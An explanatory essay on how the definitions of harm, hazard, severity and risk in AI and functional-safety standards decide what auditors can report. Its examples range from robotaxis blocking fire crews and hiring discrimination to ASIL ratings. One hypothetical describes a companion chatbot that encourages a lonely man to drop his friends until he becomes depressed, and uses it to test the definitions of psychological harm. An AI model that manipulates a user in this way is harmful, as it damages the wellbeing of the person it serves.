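# How Safety Vocabularies Shape AI Risk Standards

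## How a definition reaches an audit

A technical standard is a written agreement about how to make, test, describe or manage something, such as the thread of a screw or the strength of a child's car seat. Safety standards cover matters such as the steps a company takes before it sells a machine that could injure someone. Most are not legally required, but customers write them into contracts, courts look to them after accidents, and some laws reward companies that comply. Over the past few years, committees have been writing such standards for artificial intelligence. They took much of their vocabulary from older standards for process plants, cars, medical devices and company management, which define "harm", "failure" and "risk" in different ways from one another.

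The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish most of the international standards in this field. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain, take part in their technical committees, and a joint subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI. In Europe, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, drafts the AI standards that the European Commission has requested. CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, according to the front matter of their draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). Once such a draft becomes a European Standard, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard, so the definitions JTC 21 settles on apply in all 34 countries, including Iceland and Türkiye.

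The EU's system for developing standards is under pressure to change. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the Commission's October proposals to speed it up and involve more small companies. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Nearly every standard has the same structure. Clause 1 sets the scope, clause 2 lists other documents the reader needs in order to comply, and clause 3, "terms and definitions", is the glossary. The requirements follow, marked by the verb "shall"; "should" marks advice, and notes and "informative" annexes only explain. A glossary entry contains no "shall", so it imposes no obligation on its own. It affects the requirements through a drafting rule called substitutability, under which a reader must be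 able to replace a word with its definition wherever the word appears. Changing a definition in clause 3 therefore changes every requirement that uses the word. prEN 18228 omits part of a definition borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and the note under the entry gives substitutability as one of the reasons.

### From the glossary to the finding

Two companion European draft standards use the word "hazard". CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), numbered prEN 18286, describes the management system that a provider of AI systems has to run, and prEN 18228 describes the risk management within it. In prEN 18286, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm has its own definition.

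The scope clause limits where anyone has to apply the word. prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that come with an AI system, and expressly excludes risks that an organisation itself faces. Under clause 8.1 of prEN 18286, the provider "shall" set up, document and maintain a risk management system over the whole life of each AI system. The provider can use prEN 18228 for this, including clause 6.2.4 on identifying hazards. The results become records in a risk management file. The management system documents must be "written for an audience of auditors".

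The auditor then compares the records and any other evidence with the requirements. The draft describes an audit as a "systematic and independent process"; the company's own staff or an outside certifier can carry it out. Where the evidence falls short, the auditor reports a nonconformity, which the draft defines as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". Only a nonconformity obliges the provider to correct the fault, look for its causes, check whether similar faults exist elsewhere and keep evidence of what it did. The provider must then also inform the relevant parties, who can include the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale.

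JTC 21's draft narrows the definition of a requirement. ISO's template for management-system standards defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory. JTC 21 removed "generally implied" and recorded the removal in a note. It also changed the remaining "or" to "and", which is not recorded in the note. An auditor working from the template could at least argue that looking into some danger was an implied expectation because any competent maker would have done it. Under the draft, the auditor can no longer argue this and has to point to a sentence that states the requirement.

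In an invented example, a company builds a self-steering cart that carries linen and meals through hospital corridors. It follows an imaginary standard with three clauses: harm is physical injury to a person; a hazard is a potential source of harm; the manufacturer shall identify and document the hazards of the product. The company's file thoroughly covers crushed feet, blocked fire doors and burning batteries. The auditor notices that the cart's camera also films patients, some of them half-dressed, and sends the footage to a supplier, and that nobody at the company has analysed the possible consequences.

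The auditor cannot report the missing analysis as a nonconformity. The "shall" covers hazards, which here means potential sources of physical injury, and footage of a patient does not physically injure anyone. She can add a remark about the camera, but the company does not have to act on it. If the committee extended its definition of harm to "interference with a person's fundamental rights", the same file would be incomplete, and she would report a nonconformity at the next audit, even though the wording of the third clause had not changed.

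Data protection law would apply to the footage either way, but a different authority enforces that law at a different time, and the cart would keep its certificate in the meantime.

Other channels can also depend on the word "harm". CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft defines a complaint as a statement that an AI system breaks regulatory requirements, or that it has caused or is causing harm. Feedback that doesn't meet this definition can still reach the provider, which needs procedures for gathering information from users and other interested parties once the system is on the market. But the provider then has to identify and act on new "risk", which the glossary defines in terms of harm.

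A definition can also unintentionally leave an audit with little to assess. ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management, ties quality to the requirements of customers and other interested parties. JTC 21 narrowed it to fulfilling regulatory requirements. In *EN 18286*, a webinar for BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) examined what happens when a company applies the standard of that name although its AI is not "high-risk" under the AI Act and the Act's quality-management duty therefore does not apply. They judged about 47% of the clauses fully assessable, 37% assessable after some reinterpretation, and 16% empty. They warned that unless the company clearly declares what it is measuring itself against, the certified "quality" "collapses toward an empty statement". The warning is easier to believe because BSI sells certification and has little to gain from criticising the standard.

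### The family tree

ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out how committees should write about safety in any standard, and prEN 18286 takes its definition of "hazard" from the guide's 2014 edition. IEC 61508 is the parent standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective or control systems working correctly. ISO 26262 adapts it to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns vehicles that endanger people because a function is inadequate, even though nothing is broken. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what belongs in the safety case for a self-driving vehicle or other autonomous product. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the two ISO vehicle standards to AI components.

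On the industrial side, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, connects AI with IEC 61508. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. It describes how mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and how some forbade its use. Its successor, the TS 22440 series of technical specifications, comes from a joint group of AI specialists from SC 42 and functional safety specialists from the IEC, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

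A second line of standards begins outside product safety. ISO 31000 gives organisations of any kind guidance on managing risk to their own objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies that guidance to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 contains the requirements for an AI management system, and certifiers already audit companies against it. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the AI committee's terms, which TR 5469 adopts wholesale.

The two European texts each draw on more than one tradition. prEN 18228, on risk management, follows the product-safety tradition and keeps ISO 31000 in an informative annex. prEN 18286, on quality management, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in its chapters on leadership, planning and review, but Naderi and colleagues compare its middle chapters, which cover the product's life cycle, with the quality standard for medical devices.

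### How words pass from one standard to the next

Readers can trace each borrowed definition through a note in square brackets that names its source. If the definition was changed, the note lists the changes after the word "modified". TR 5469 takes "harm", "hazard" and "systematic failure" unchanged from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. It has two labelled entries for "risk", one from IEC 61508 and one from ISO 31000, and states that only the IEC 61508 definition applies in the body of the report.

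prEN 18228 has more varied parents. "Intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" come from the AI Act. "Procedure" and "process" come from ISO 9000. "Risk management" comes from a guide for writers of medical device standards, and "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the standard on risk in medical devices. A firm that sells recruitment software will thus keep the same kind of file, under the same definition, as a maker of infusion pumps.

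The word "modified" covers very different kinds of edits. Both drafts replace the AI Act's "may" with "can" because "may" grants permission in a standard, and this doesn't change the substance. Removing "generally implied" from the definition of "requirement" is also labelled "modified". The notes often don't give a reason for a change, so readers have to compare the two texts to see whether it matters.

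Definitions differ even between documents from the same committee. In prEN 18228 a process delivers an "intended result", while in prEN 18286 it delivers "a result", which on a plain reading includes unintended ones. Cross-references also go out of date. The October 2025 draft of prEN 18286 credits its definitions of harm and risk to entries 3.3 and 3.19 of prEN 18228, but in the May 2026 text of prEN 18228 they are entries 3.6.3 and 3.6.5. Both drafts borrow from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced. When a source definition changes, a standard that borrowed it keeps the old wording until its own committee reopens the text.

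### What European law adds

Under the AI Act, a definition can have legal effects well beyond an audit if it appears in a harmonised standard, which a European body writes at the Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a high-risk AI system that conforms to it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's standardisation request ties this presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity.

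Clause 4.4.3 of prEN 18286 lets providers use other standards or even their own technical solutions, but they must then justify their measures and supply objective evidence that they meet every essential requirement. Following the harmonised standard is much less work. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so if a glossary is narrower than the Act, the provider must still meet whatever the Act requires beyond the standard. But a provider that has passed its audit has little reason to look for those gaps.

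How much of this is in force? As of early December 2026, one text is and the others are not.

prEN 18286 has lost its prefix. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that the formal vote closed on 11 June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026 on 30 July as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The wording moved on the way. The final draft had a note, absent in October 2025, under which "provider" means the provider of a high-risk AI system, as Naderi and colleagues point out. The October text is therefore good evidence of how the committee thinks, and an unsafe guide to the exact words now in force.

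prEN 18228 is still a draft, and for the vocabulary of risk it is the more important of the two, because it serves Article 9, on risk management. It went to enquiry, the round in which national members comment, in May 2026. The German round ran from 11 September to 11 November, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. The committee has to work through the comments before a formal vote, and until the Official Journal cites the result, no presumption attaches to it.

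ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was at the committee stage in spring 2026. The comment period on Part 3, which collects examples of application, closed on 11 April. Because TS 22440 is an international specification outside the Commission's standardisation request, following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

These delays have already changed the law. The 2026 regulation amending the AI Act (on EUR-Lex) cites the late preparation of standards in its second recital. The duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, so there is still time to debate the definitions.

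### Two views of what a definition does

The hospital cart example suggests that a definition can make a risk impossible to record. An auditor may see the risk clearly but have no clause to report it under, so the certificate, the corrective action and the notice to the authorities don't account for it.

Many standards writers would defend narrow definitions as a way to divide work between documents. They would say that no document can cover everything, so a glossary marks where one document's scope ends and another's begins. In their view, narrow definitions also let engineers do one thing properly, with methods that suit it. For example, TR 5469 covers only functional safety, but it includes a note referring readers to ISO 21448 for the limits of a system's performance.

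Which of the two is right depends, for each word, on whether the neighbouring standard exists and applies to the same product and company. For example, TR 5469 covers equipment of all kinds, but its note points to ISO 21448, which covers road vehicles. A maker of factory robots who follows the note would therefore find a standard that doesn't cover its product.

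## Which losses count as harm

Harm is the first word to compare, because the definitions of hazard, severity and risk all refer to it. Every standard counts physical injury to a person, such as a burn from a machine, as harm. The standards differ on whether damage to property or the death of an animal counts, and most leave out discrimination, such as a program rejecting a job applicant because of her sex.

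*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions from the vehicle standards. The table combines its summaries with the industrial definition and two European ones, from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on quality management and its later draft on risk management, prEN 18228. ISO 21448 has no row because it takes its definitions of risk and harm from ISO 26262.

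| Standard | Term | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | harm | physical injury or damage to people's health |
| IEC 61508 (2010), as reproduced in TR 5469 (2024) | harm | physical injury or damage to people's health; damage to property or the environment |
| UL 4600 | loss | substantive adverse outcomes, from damage to property or the environment, through injury or death of animals, to injury or death of people |
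| prEN 18286 (October 2025) | harm | injury or damage to health; interference with the fundamental rights of a person or group; damage to property or the environment |
| prEN 18228 (May 2026) | harm | injury or damage to the health of a person or group; interference with fundamental rights |

The last two rows come from the same committee, JTC 21, but differ on when property damage counts as harm. prEN 18286 credits its definition to an earlier text of prEN 18228, so in autumn 2025 both drafts counted property damage as harm. By May 2026 the committee had removed property and the environment from the definition in prEN 18228, and the source line under the entry records the deletion. Under a note in prEN 18228, damage to property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure, still counts as harm when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

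If a sorting robot starts a fire in an empty, isolated warehouse, the fire is harm under the October definition. Under the May definition, the provider could argue that it isn't, because nobody was there to be injured. The owner might answer that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so the loss still counts as harm because it interferes with a right. It is uncertain whether this argument would work against a private company, because some fundamental rights bind only states. prEN 18228 has a separate term for rights that private parties must respect, "privately enforceable right", but the definition of harm refers to fundamental rights in general.

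The deletion brings the draft into line with Article 9 of the AI Act, which concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it also introduces an error. prEN 18228 copies the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm "to property or the environment", and cross-references its own definition of harm. If a reader replaces the word "harm" with that definition, following the substitutability rule, the result is serious injury to health, or interference with rights, to property, which makes no sense. An enquiry is meant to catch such errors, and the committee will probably fix this one.

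### The blocked fire engine

Robotaxis are the hardest case for these definitions. A driverless car in a situation it can't handle may stop, because a stationary car is less likely to hit anybody. In San Francisco, robotaxis obstructed fire crews and other emergency workers. The city's emergency responders reported interference at least 55 times, according to Koopman and Widen, who also cite a later count of 74 from the fire department. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person.

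That statement fits the obstructions better than the full list. Koopman and Widen also mention a collision with a fire truck among the 74, and elsewhere they describe a robotaxi's crash with a fire truck that injured a passenger. Such a collision is harm under every definition in the table. It is harder to decide whether the cars that only blocked the way caused harm.

Suppose a robotaxi blocks a street and delays rescuers for two minutes while a flat burns around the corner. Under ISO 26262, a burn the tenant suffers during those two minutes counts as harm, though the delay itself does not. The definition covers injury to persons and doesn't require them to be in the car or in its path. Because a risk analysis deals with possible injuries, an engineer could list "delayed rescue" as a route to injury under this definition even if nobody had been burned. The obstacle is the standard's definition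 of a hazard, which requires malfunctioning behaviour, and this car stopped as its designers intended.

The engineer would also struggle to rate the entry. ISO 26262 grades a hazardous event by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved can control it. The tenant can't see the car, so she has no control over it. The severity of her burns depends mainly on the fire, which the car's manufacturer knows nothing about.

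Under IEC 61508, harm includes damage to the flat as well as injury to the tenant. If the two minutes result in the loss of a second room, that is harm even if she is out shopping.

UL 4600 also includes the room, and its general phrase, "a substantive adverse outcome", might cover the delay too. But the examples that follow the phrase are all damage, injury or death, which suggests that it doesn't. Koopman and Widen explain that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means for the vehicle. One company could therefore list obstruction of an emergency vehicle among its losses while a competitor left it out. An assessor could hold the first company to its list, but with the competitor would have to argue from the standard's long lists of points to consider.

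The note in prEN 18228 comes closest to making the obstruction itself a harm. If a fire service counts as critical infrastructure, disrupting it is harm as soon as the disruption *can* lead to an injury, even if nobody is injured. The note is of limited use for robotaxis, because the AI Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval law. But the same wording would apply to AI software that assigns ambulances to calls, for example.

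So an assessor can record the delay to a stranger's rescue, but mostly as a cause of harm. Proving the harm afterwards is much harder, because it requires showing what would have happened if the engine had arrived on time. If, to use invented figures, a life is at stake in one blocked call out of 100, and the delay decides the outcome in one out of 20 of those, the expected number of deaths over 74 incidents is 74 × 1/100 × 1/20, or 0.037. A city would then see no deaths about 96% of the time. San Francisco has no proven victim, which is what one would expect whether the obstruction was harmless or carried a risk that a safety engineer would want to reduce.

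An injury-based definition can also encourage unsafe designs. Koopman and Widen point out that a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can increase the risk to society by delaying emergency vehicles. Avoiding the crash improves the company's safety record, but nobody is likely to connect any additional burns caused by the delay, which appear in hospital records, with the stopped robotaxi.

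Eleven of the 74 reported incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen note that emergency crews there are among the busiest in the country, which probably explains at least part of the concentration. None of the vehicle definitions takes into account who suffers a loss. Under ISO 26262, the total harm would be the same if all the injuries occurred in one disadvantaged neighbourhood.

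### Discrimination without injury

CEN-CENELEC gives hiring as one of its main examples of high-risk AI. A program that ranks applicants for an office job might learn from past decisions to mark down women with a gap in their employment. This would injure no one and break nothing, so it would not count as harm under ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, and the examples in UL 4600 include nothing like it. A car standard isn't expected to cover recruitment, but an analyst who applies one of these glossaries to an AI product will have no category for the problem.

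Both European drafts count discrimination as harm because it interferes with a fundamental right. prEN 18228 defines interference as "impairment of the protection provided" and adds that it doesn't require any detriment, material or immaterial. An applicant who faces discrimination has therefore been harmed even if she would have lost to a stronger candidate anyway. The same is true if she never learns that software ranked her, since the note to the definition makes the person's awareness irrelevant. Her view of the matter can be taken into account, but it doesn't settle whether an interference occurred. The auditor in the hospital cart example would have had a clause to cite, because the drafters' example of interference without detriment is someone looking at personal information without consent.

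This definition is very wide. Many rights are qualified, meaning the law permits interference with them under certain conditions, but a permitted interference is still an interference. A bank that scans its customers' payments for fraud interferes with their privacy, usually lawfully. On a plain reading of prEN 18228, the scanning software causes harm every time it runs, so the probability of harm is 1. The provider's analysis therefore depends on how serious the interference is and whether it can be justified, rather than on how likely it is.

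### Distress from a chatbot

Psychological harm is less clear-cut than discrimination. For example, a companion chatbot might encourage a lonely man to drop his remaining friends. After some months he is miserable, and later a doctor diagnoses depression.

Depression should count as damage to health under almost all the standards. The doubt comes from the word "physical" in IEC 61508, whose definition of harm includes "physical injury or damage to the health of people". A reader can apply "physical" to the injury alone or to both the injury and the damage. ISO 26262 has nearly the same phrase. ISO/IEC Guide 51 dropped "physical" in its 2014 edition, and the European drafts, which follow that edition, don't have it.

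The man's misery in the months before his diagnosis may not count as harm. A note in prEN 18286 explains that harm can be material or immaterial and includes psychological, societal and economic harm. But a note can't widen the definition, so misery still has to qualify as damage to health or interference with a right. prEN 18228 is worded more carefully, using "psychological" to describe interference with fundamental rights rather than harm in general. To record the man's isolation, an assessor would have to name the right involved, perhaps the Charter's right to mental integrity, and explain how a conversation he chose to have impaired the protection of that right. A provider could dispute both steps. The clearest entry in the file would come only once he was ill, which is late for a document meant to prevent harm.

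A companion chatbot isn't necessarily a high-risk system under the AI Act. If it isn't, its provider has no duty under Article 9 to keep a risk file.

### Do rights come in degrees?

Both European drafts define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so every harm needs a severity, including interference with a right. Gornet and Maxwell argued in 2024 that rights do not fit on a severity scale. The terms defined in prEN 18228 illustrate this difficulty.

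The draft defines an absolute right as one that nobody may limit under any circumstances, even in a state of emergency. The ban on torture is the usual example. A provider cannot classify some torture as minor and accept a few cases a year, as an engineer can with bruised fingers.

Qualified rights, such as privacy, raise a different problem. Whether hidden filming is lawful depends on who is filming, for what purpose, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. If police with a warrant and a landlord acting out of spite each hid the same camera in the same hallway, the tenants would lose the same amount of privacy. A scale that measured that loss would score both cases the same, even though only the landlord would be breaking the law.

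Rights also lack a common unit of measurement. A recruitment company may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its software discriminates, but collecting the data intrudes on their privacy. No severity table shows how to weigh the intrusion on privacy against the discrimination.

Others accept that interference has levels but want to know how to measure them. d.pia.lab (2025), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the Commission that Article 9 applies only where there is a risk to fundamental rights, and that this notion remains unclear. It asked for examples and a more detailed method for assessing the level of interference. It also raised the question of rights that come from ordinary EU legislation rather than the Charter.

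JTC 21's drafts contain a partial reply. prEN 18286 defines severity as a measure of the possible consequences of harm and adds that the measure needn't be a number. For rights, a further note lists what to consider:

- the nature and strength of the harm
- its significance and scale, counted in the individuals and groups whose rights are at risk
- whether anyone can put it right
- whether it affects people under 18 or others whom the system puts at disproportionate risk.

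An annex to prEN 18286 recommends, but does not require, that providers begin consulting the people concerned before design work starts. The aims of consultation may include identifying risks to rights and deciding which risks are acceptable. A provider that can't reach those people directly can consult human rights organisations or other independent experts instead.

The list does answer part of the objection. A leak of ten home addresses, deleted within the hour, is clearly less serious than the permanent publication of ten thousand children's medical records. Judges make such comparisons when deciding whether an interference was proportionate. A provider with several problems and one team of engineers could use the list to decide which problem to fix first.

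The list is much less help in deciding when to stop reducing a risk. It has no entry for the purpose of an interference or for whether it was necessary, which are what distinguish the police camera from the landlord's. The provider has to address those questions in the "risk acceptability criteria" that prEN 18228 requires it to establish. The criteria must be objective, but the draft doesn't fix any acceptable level. Its Annex C has one section on how the protection of rights varies and another on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with them. By giving rights their own section, the drafters concede to the critics that the ordinary method for injuries won't do for rights. But Annex C is informative, so a provider is free to depart from it.

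The newer draft has also dropped the list from its definition of severity. prEN 18286 credits the entry to the earlier text of prEN 18228, but the May 2026 entry in prEN 18228 keeps only the remark about numbers. The committee also improved the definition itself, so that severity now measures the consequences of a hazard rather than those of harm. Since an interference needs no detriment, secretly looking at someone's file could be a harm without consequences under the old wording, and its severity would be nil. Under the new wording, the intrusion is itself a consequence, so its severity can be measured.

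The drafters' reply therefore helps to rank interferences but not to decide which are acceptable. The acceptable level of physical risk also depends on society's values, but a maker of power saws can consult decades of injury statistics and compare its product with saws already accepted on the market. The provider of a recruitment program has few precedents, and the court judgment that would set one may come years after the program goes on sale.

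### Losses that no definition reaches

In prEN 18228, a person is an individual human being and only human beings have fundamental rights, so a court, a newspaper or an electoral commission is not a person and has no such rights. Suppose a cheap AI tool lets anyone draft a plausible lawsuit in ten minutes, and a district court receives five times as many claims as before. Judges start to skim the files, and cases take years longer. An analyst could record this as interference with each party's right to a hearing within a reasonable time. But no single lawsuit caused the delay, and several companies may sell such tools, so each provider can truthfully say that its own contribution is close to zero.

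The notes of both European drafts use the word "societal", which has the same limits as "psychological", although it seems broader. In prEN 18228 it describes a kind of interference with rights, so the analyst must still identify people whose rights were interfered with.

The risk management draft once had a wider scope. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) described a draft that covered risks with potential impacts beyond individuals, and mentioned that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The English scope of May 2026 does not mention impacts beyond individuals. A Slovenian summary published with prEN 18228 apparently still has the old scope, which includes impacts on individuals, organisations, the market and society.

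The law's stated aims are also broader than the draft's definition. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, used the phrase "fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law" in its submission to the consultation on the AI Act. A provider who follows prEN 18228 has to consider democracy only where an individual's rights are affected.

A fair defence of this is that a company with 30 employees can't estimate the probability that its product will weaken a parliament, and requiring it to do so would mostly produce paperwork. The AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" do cover effects on society as a whole, but they apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The seller of the lawsuit tool may only be renting such a model, and the model's developer may never have thought about district courts.

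Animals are in a similar position, and only UL 4600 mentions them. Under IEC 61508 and prEN 18286, a cow injured by a milking robot is damaged property, and a fox killed by a robot mower is at best part of the environment. Under prEN 18228, the farmer might still invoke the right to property for the cow, but nobody could invoke it for the fox.

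## What may be listed as a hazard

A safety analysis starts with a list of hazards, the things that could lead to harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the third edition of Guide 51, has the widest definition of a hazard, a "potential source of harm". Under this definition, a pan of hot oil and a moving car are both hazards, even if nothing is wrong with either. According to the guide, all products include hazards, so a "safe" product can't be one without any.

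The guide defines two related terms. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, such as a toddler standing next to the stove. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as the pan tipping over. The probability of harm depends on the exposure, the likelihood of the event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

This definition does not specify where the danger comes from. The *hazard* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has the same definition, with a note that writers may name kinds of hazard by their origin or expected harm, as in "electric shock hazard" or "drowning hazard".

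### A condition about the cause

ISO 26262 defines a hazard partly by its origin. In the 2018 edition, a hazard is a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item, the vehicle system under analysis. Roughly, the item has to fail or do something its designers didn't intend. A note under the entry, reproduced in English on the Korean glossary page *ISO 26262 용어*, restricts this definition to the ISO 26262 series and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general one.

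The extra condition may be unnecessary, because the scope clause in Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) already limits the standard to hazards that come from malfunctioning behaviour. Under the general definition, an engineer could have recorded a danger with another cause as "hazard, out of scope", and a reader would have known that somebody else had to deal with it. Under the narrow definition, that danger isn't a hazard, so the engineer can't list it as one.

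The standard doesn't always use "hazard" in the narrow sense. The same scope clause excludes hazards related to electric shock, fire, smoke and the like, unless malfunctioning behaviour directly causes them. The standard's definition already rules out hazards with any other cause, so the exclusion makes sense only if "hazard" has its general meaning.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for vehicles that endanger people even though nothing is broken, adapts the earlier definition of "hazard" and records three edits. It replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level", and it deletes the note. The definition had to change because the old one covered only hazards caused by malfunctions, which would have excluded every hazard the new standard addresses.

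The definition of a hazard in ISO 21448 is nearly circular, because a hazard comes from hazardous behaviour and the glossary has no entry for "hazardous behaviour". According to a note on acceptance criteria, physical parameters can define when a behaviour counts as hazardous. In practice, a manufacturer can largely decide how hard a car may brake for no reason before the braking counts as hazardous.

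### From a hazard to an integrity level

ISO 26262 turns hazards into requirements through a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment, which is in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). For a car with automatic emergency braking, the engineers first define the item, which consists of a camera, the software that interprets its pictures, and the link to the brakes. They then go through the ways the function can malfunction: failing to brake, braking too weakly, braking too hard, or braking when the road is clear. If a chip in the camera breaks and the car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist, the hazard is the unwanted braking.

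How dangerous this is depends on where the car is, so the engineers combine each hazard with operational situations, such as driving on a motorway. Each combination is a hazardous event, a narrower use of the term than in Guide 51. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark. The engineers rate every hazardous event on three scales:

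- Severity, from S0 to S3, grades the possible injuries with the help of a medical scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the operational situation arises.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how well the people involved can avert the injury. C3 is the worst rating.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a simple way to work it out, which is to add the three digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A total of 6 or less gives no ASIL, and neither does a zero on any scale. With invented ratings, the unwanted braking might come out like this:

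| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, another car close behind | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Town traffic | S2 | E4 | C1 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Car park at walking pace | S1 | E3 | C1 | 5 | no ASIL |

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard on a clear road". The goal takes the highest level among the events it covers, here ASIL C. That level determines which of the standard's requirements apply to the camera, the software and the brakes. One goal can cover several hazards, so the final list is usually short. The American road safety agency, NHTSA (2018), followed this process for a generic system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, and identified five safety goals for the vehicle.

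None of the ratings depends on how often the camera chip breaks. Exposure is the likelihood of the situation, which here is having a car close behind on a motorway. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) describes exposure as the likelihood of the hazard itself, which would make the procedure circular. A company could promise a reliable camera, get a low ASIL because of the promise, and then skip the work needed to make the camera reliable.

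### Controllability without a driver

If the steering pulls to one side, a driver can hold the wheel and slow down. Suppose a steering fault is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C2 for controllability with a driver on board. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3, so the sum of the three ratings rises from 9 to 10 and the fault moves from ASIL C to ASIL D.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects this rise to C3 in general from level 3 of driving automation upwards, because the person in the car may be blind or never have learned to drive. That reason fits levels 4 and 5, where the car needs no human back-up, but not level 3, where a user must be able to take over when necessary.

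Higher levels add costs for existing parts as well as new ones. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that the automated system relies on older parts of the vehicle. These must then meet stricter requirements than their designers planned for, so engineers have to analyse them again.

Controllability still has meaning in a driverless car, though. The official definition in ISO's vocabulary (2018) refers to "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) comes close to concluding that controllability has no meaning in such a car. It quotes the definition as referring to the reactions of "the driver", which is narrower than the official wording, and argues that the controllability classes can't apply directly at levels 4 and 5.

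In the motorway example, the driver of the car behind has to react. Her chances of avoiding a crash are the same whether or not the car in front has a driver, so the braking stays at C2 and ASIL C. Removing the driver raises the rating only for hazards that a driver could have corrected. It also eliminates some hazards, such as a radio suddenly blaring at full volume and startling the driver.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262* proposes two replacements for driver control. One is predictability, which is how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. This fits the existing definition, because a pedestrian who can tell that a car is about to pull out has a better chance of getting out of its way.

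Transferability, the system's own ability to fall back to a safe condition, is a bigger change. The official definition of controllability mentions only support from "external measures", and a back-up computer inside the automated system isn't external to it. If the back-up improved the controllability rating, it would lower the required integrity level. That might include the level required of the back-up itself, just when everyone on board depends on it. The proposal would need a rule to prevent this.

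Engineers can carry out the procedure for a vehicle with nobody in it. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) did so for one that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. It found that the lack of human supervision placed exceptionally high demands on the system.

### Two cars that brake for nothing

In a variation of the motorway example, the camera chip works, but the software mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle and the car brakes just as hard. The driver behind sees the same brake lights at the same distance. Severity, exposure and controllability would also be the same, because none of them depends on why the car braked.

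Under Guide 51, both cars present a hazard. Under ISO 26262, only the car with the broken chip does, if the software in the other car handled the picture as its designers specified. The shadow makes that other car brake hard on a clear road, which violates the safety goal, but the standard's requirements protect the goal only against failures. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe.

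The same introduction concedes that such weaknesses could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults in the design. It keeps them separate because the measures against them are different, which is a good reason. A second camera of the same type protects against a broken chip, but it would record the same shadow. Engineers need a different kind of sensor, better training pictures, or tests on many roads in varied light, and they can't assess this weakness from the chip's failure rates.

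ISO 21448 counts the shadow case as a hazard and gives a very similar example, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Its definition of a hazard, read literally, also includes the broken chip, because the definition depends on the vehicle's behavior and not on the internal fault. But the scope clause excludes the chip because ISO 26262 covers it.

This divides the work better than a narrow definition does. An engineer can call both dangers hazards, and a table in the introduction shows which standard covers which cause. For example, the laser standard IEC 60825 covers eye damage from the beam of a lidar, a laser sensor.

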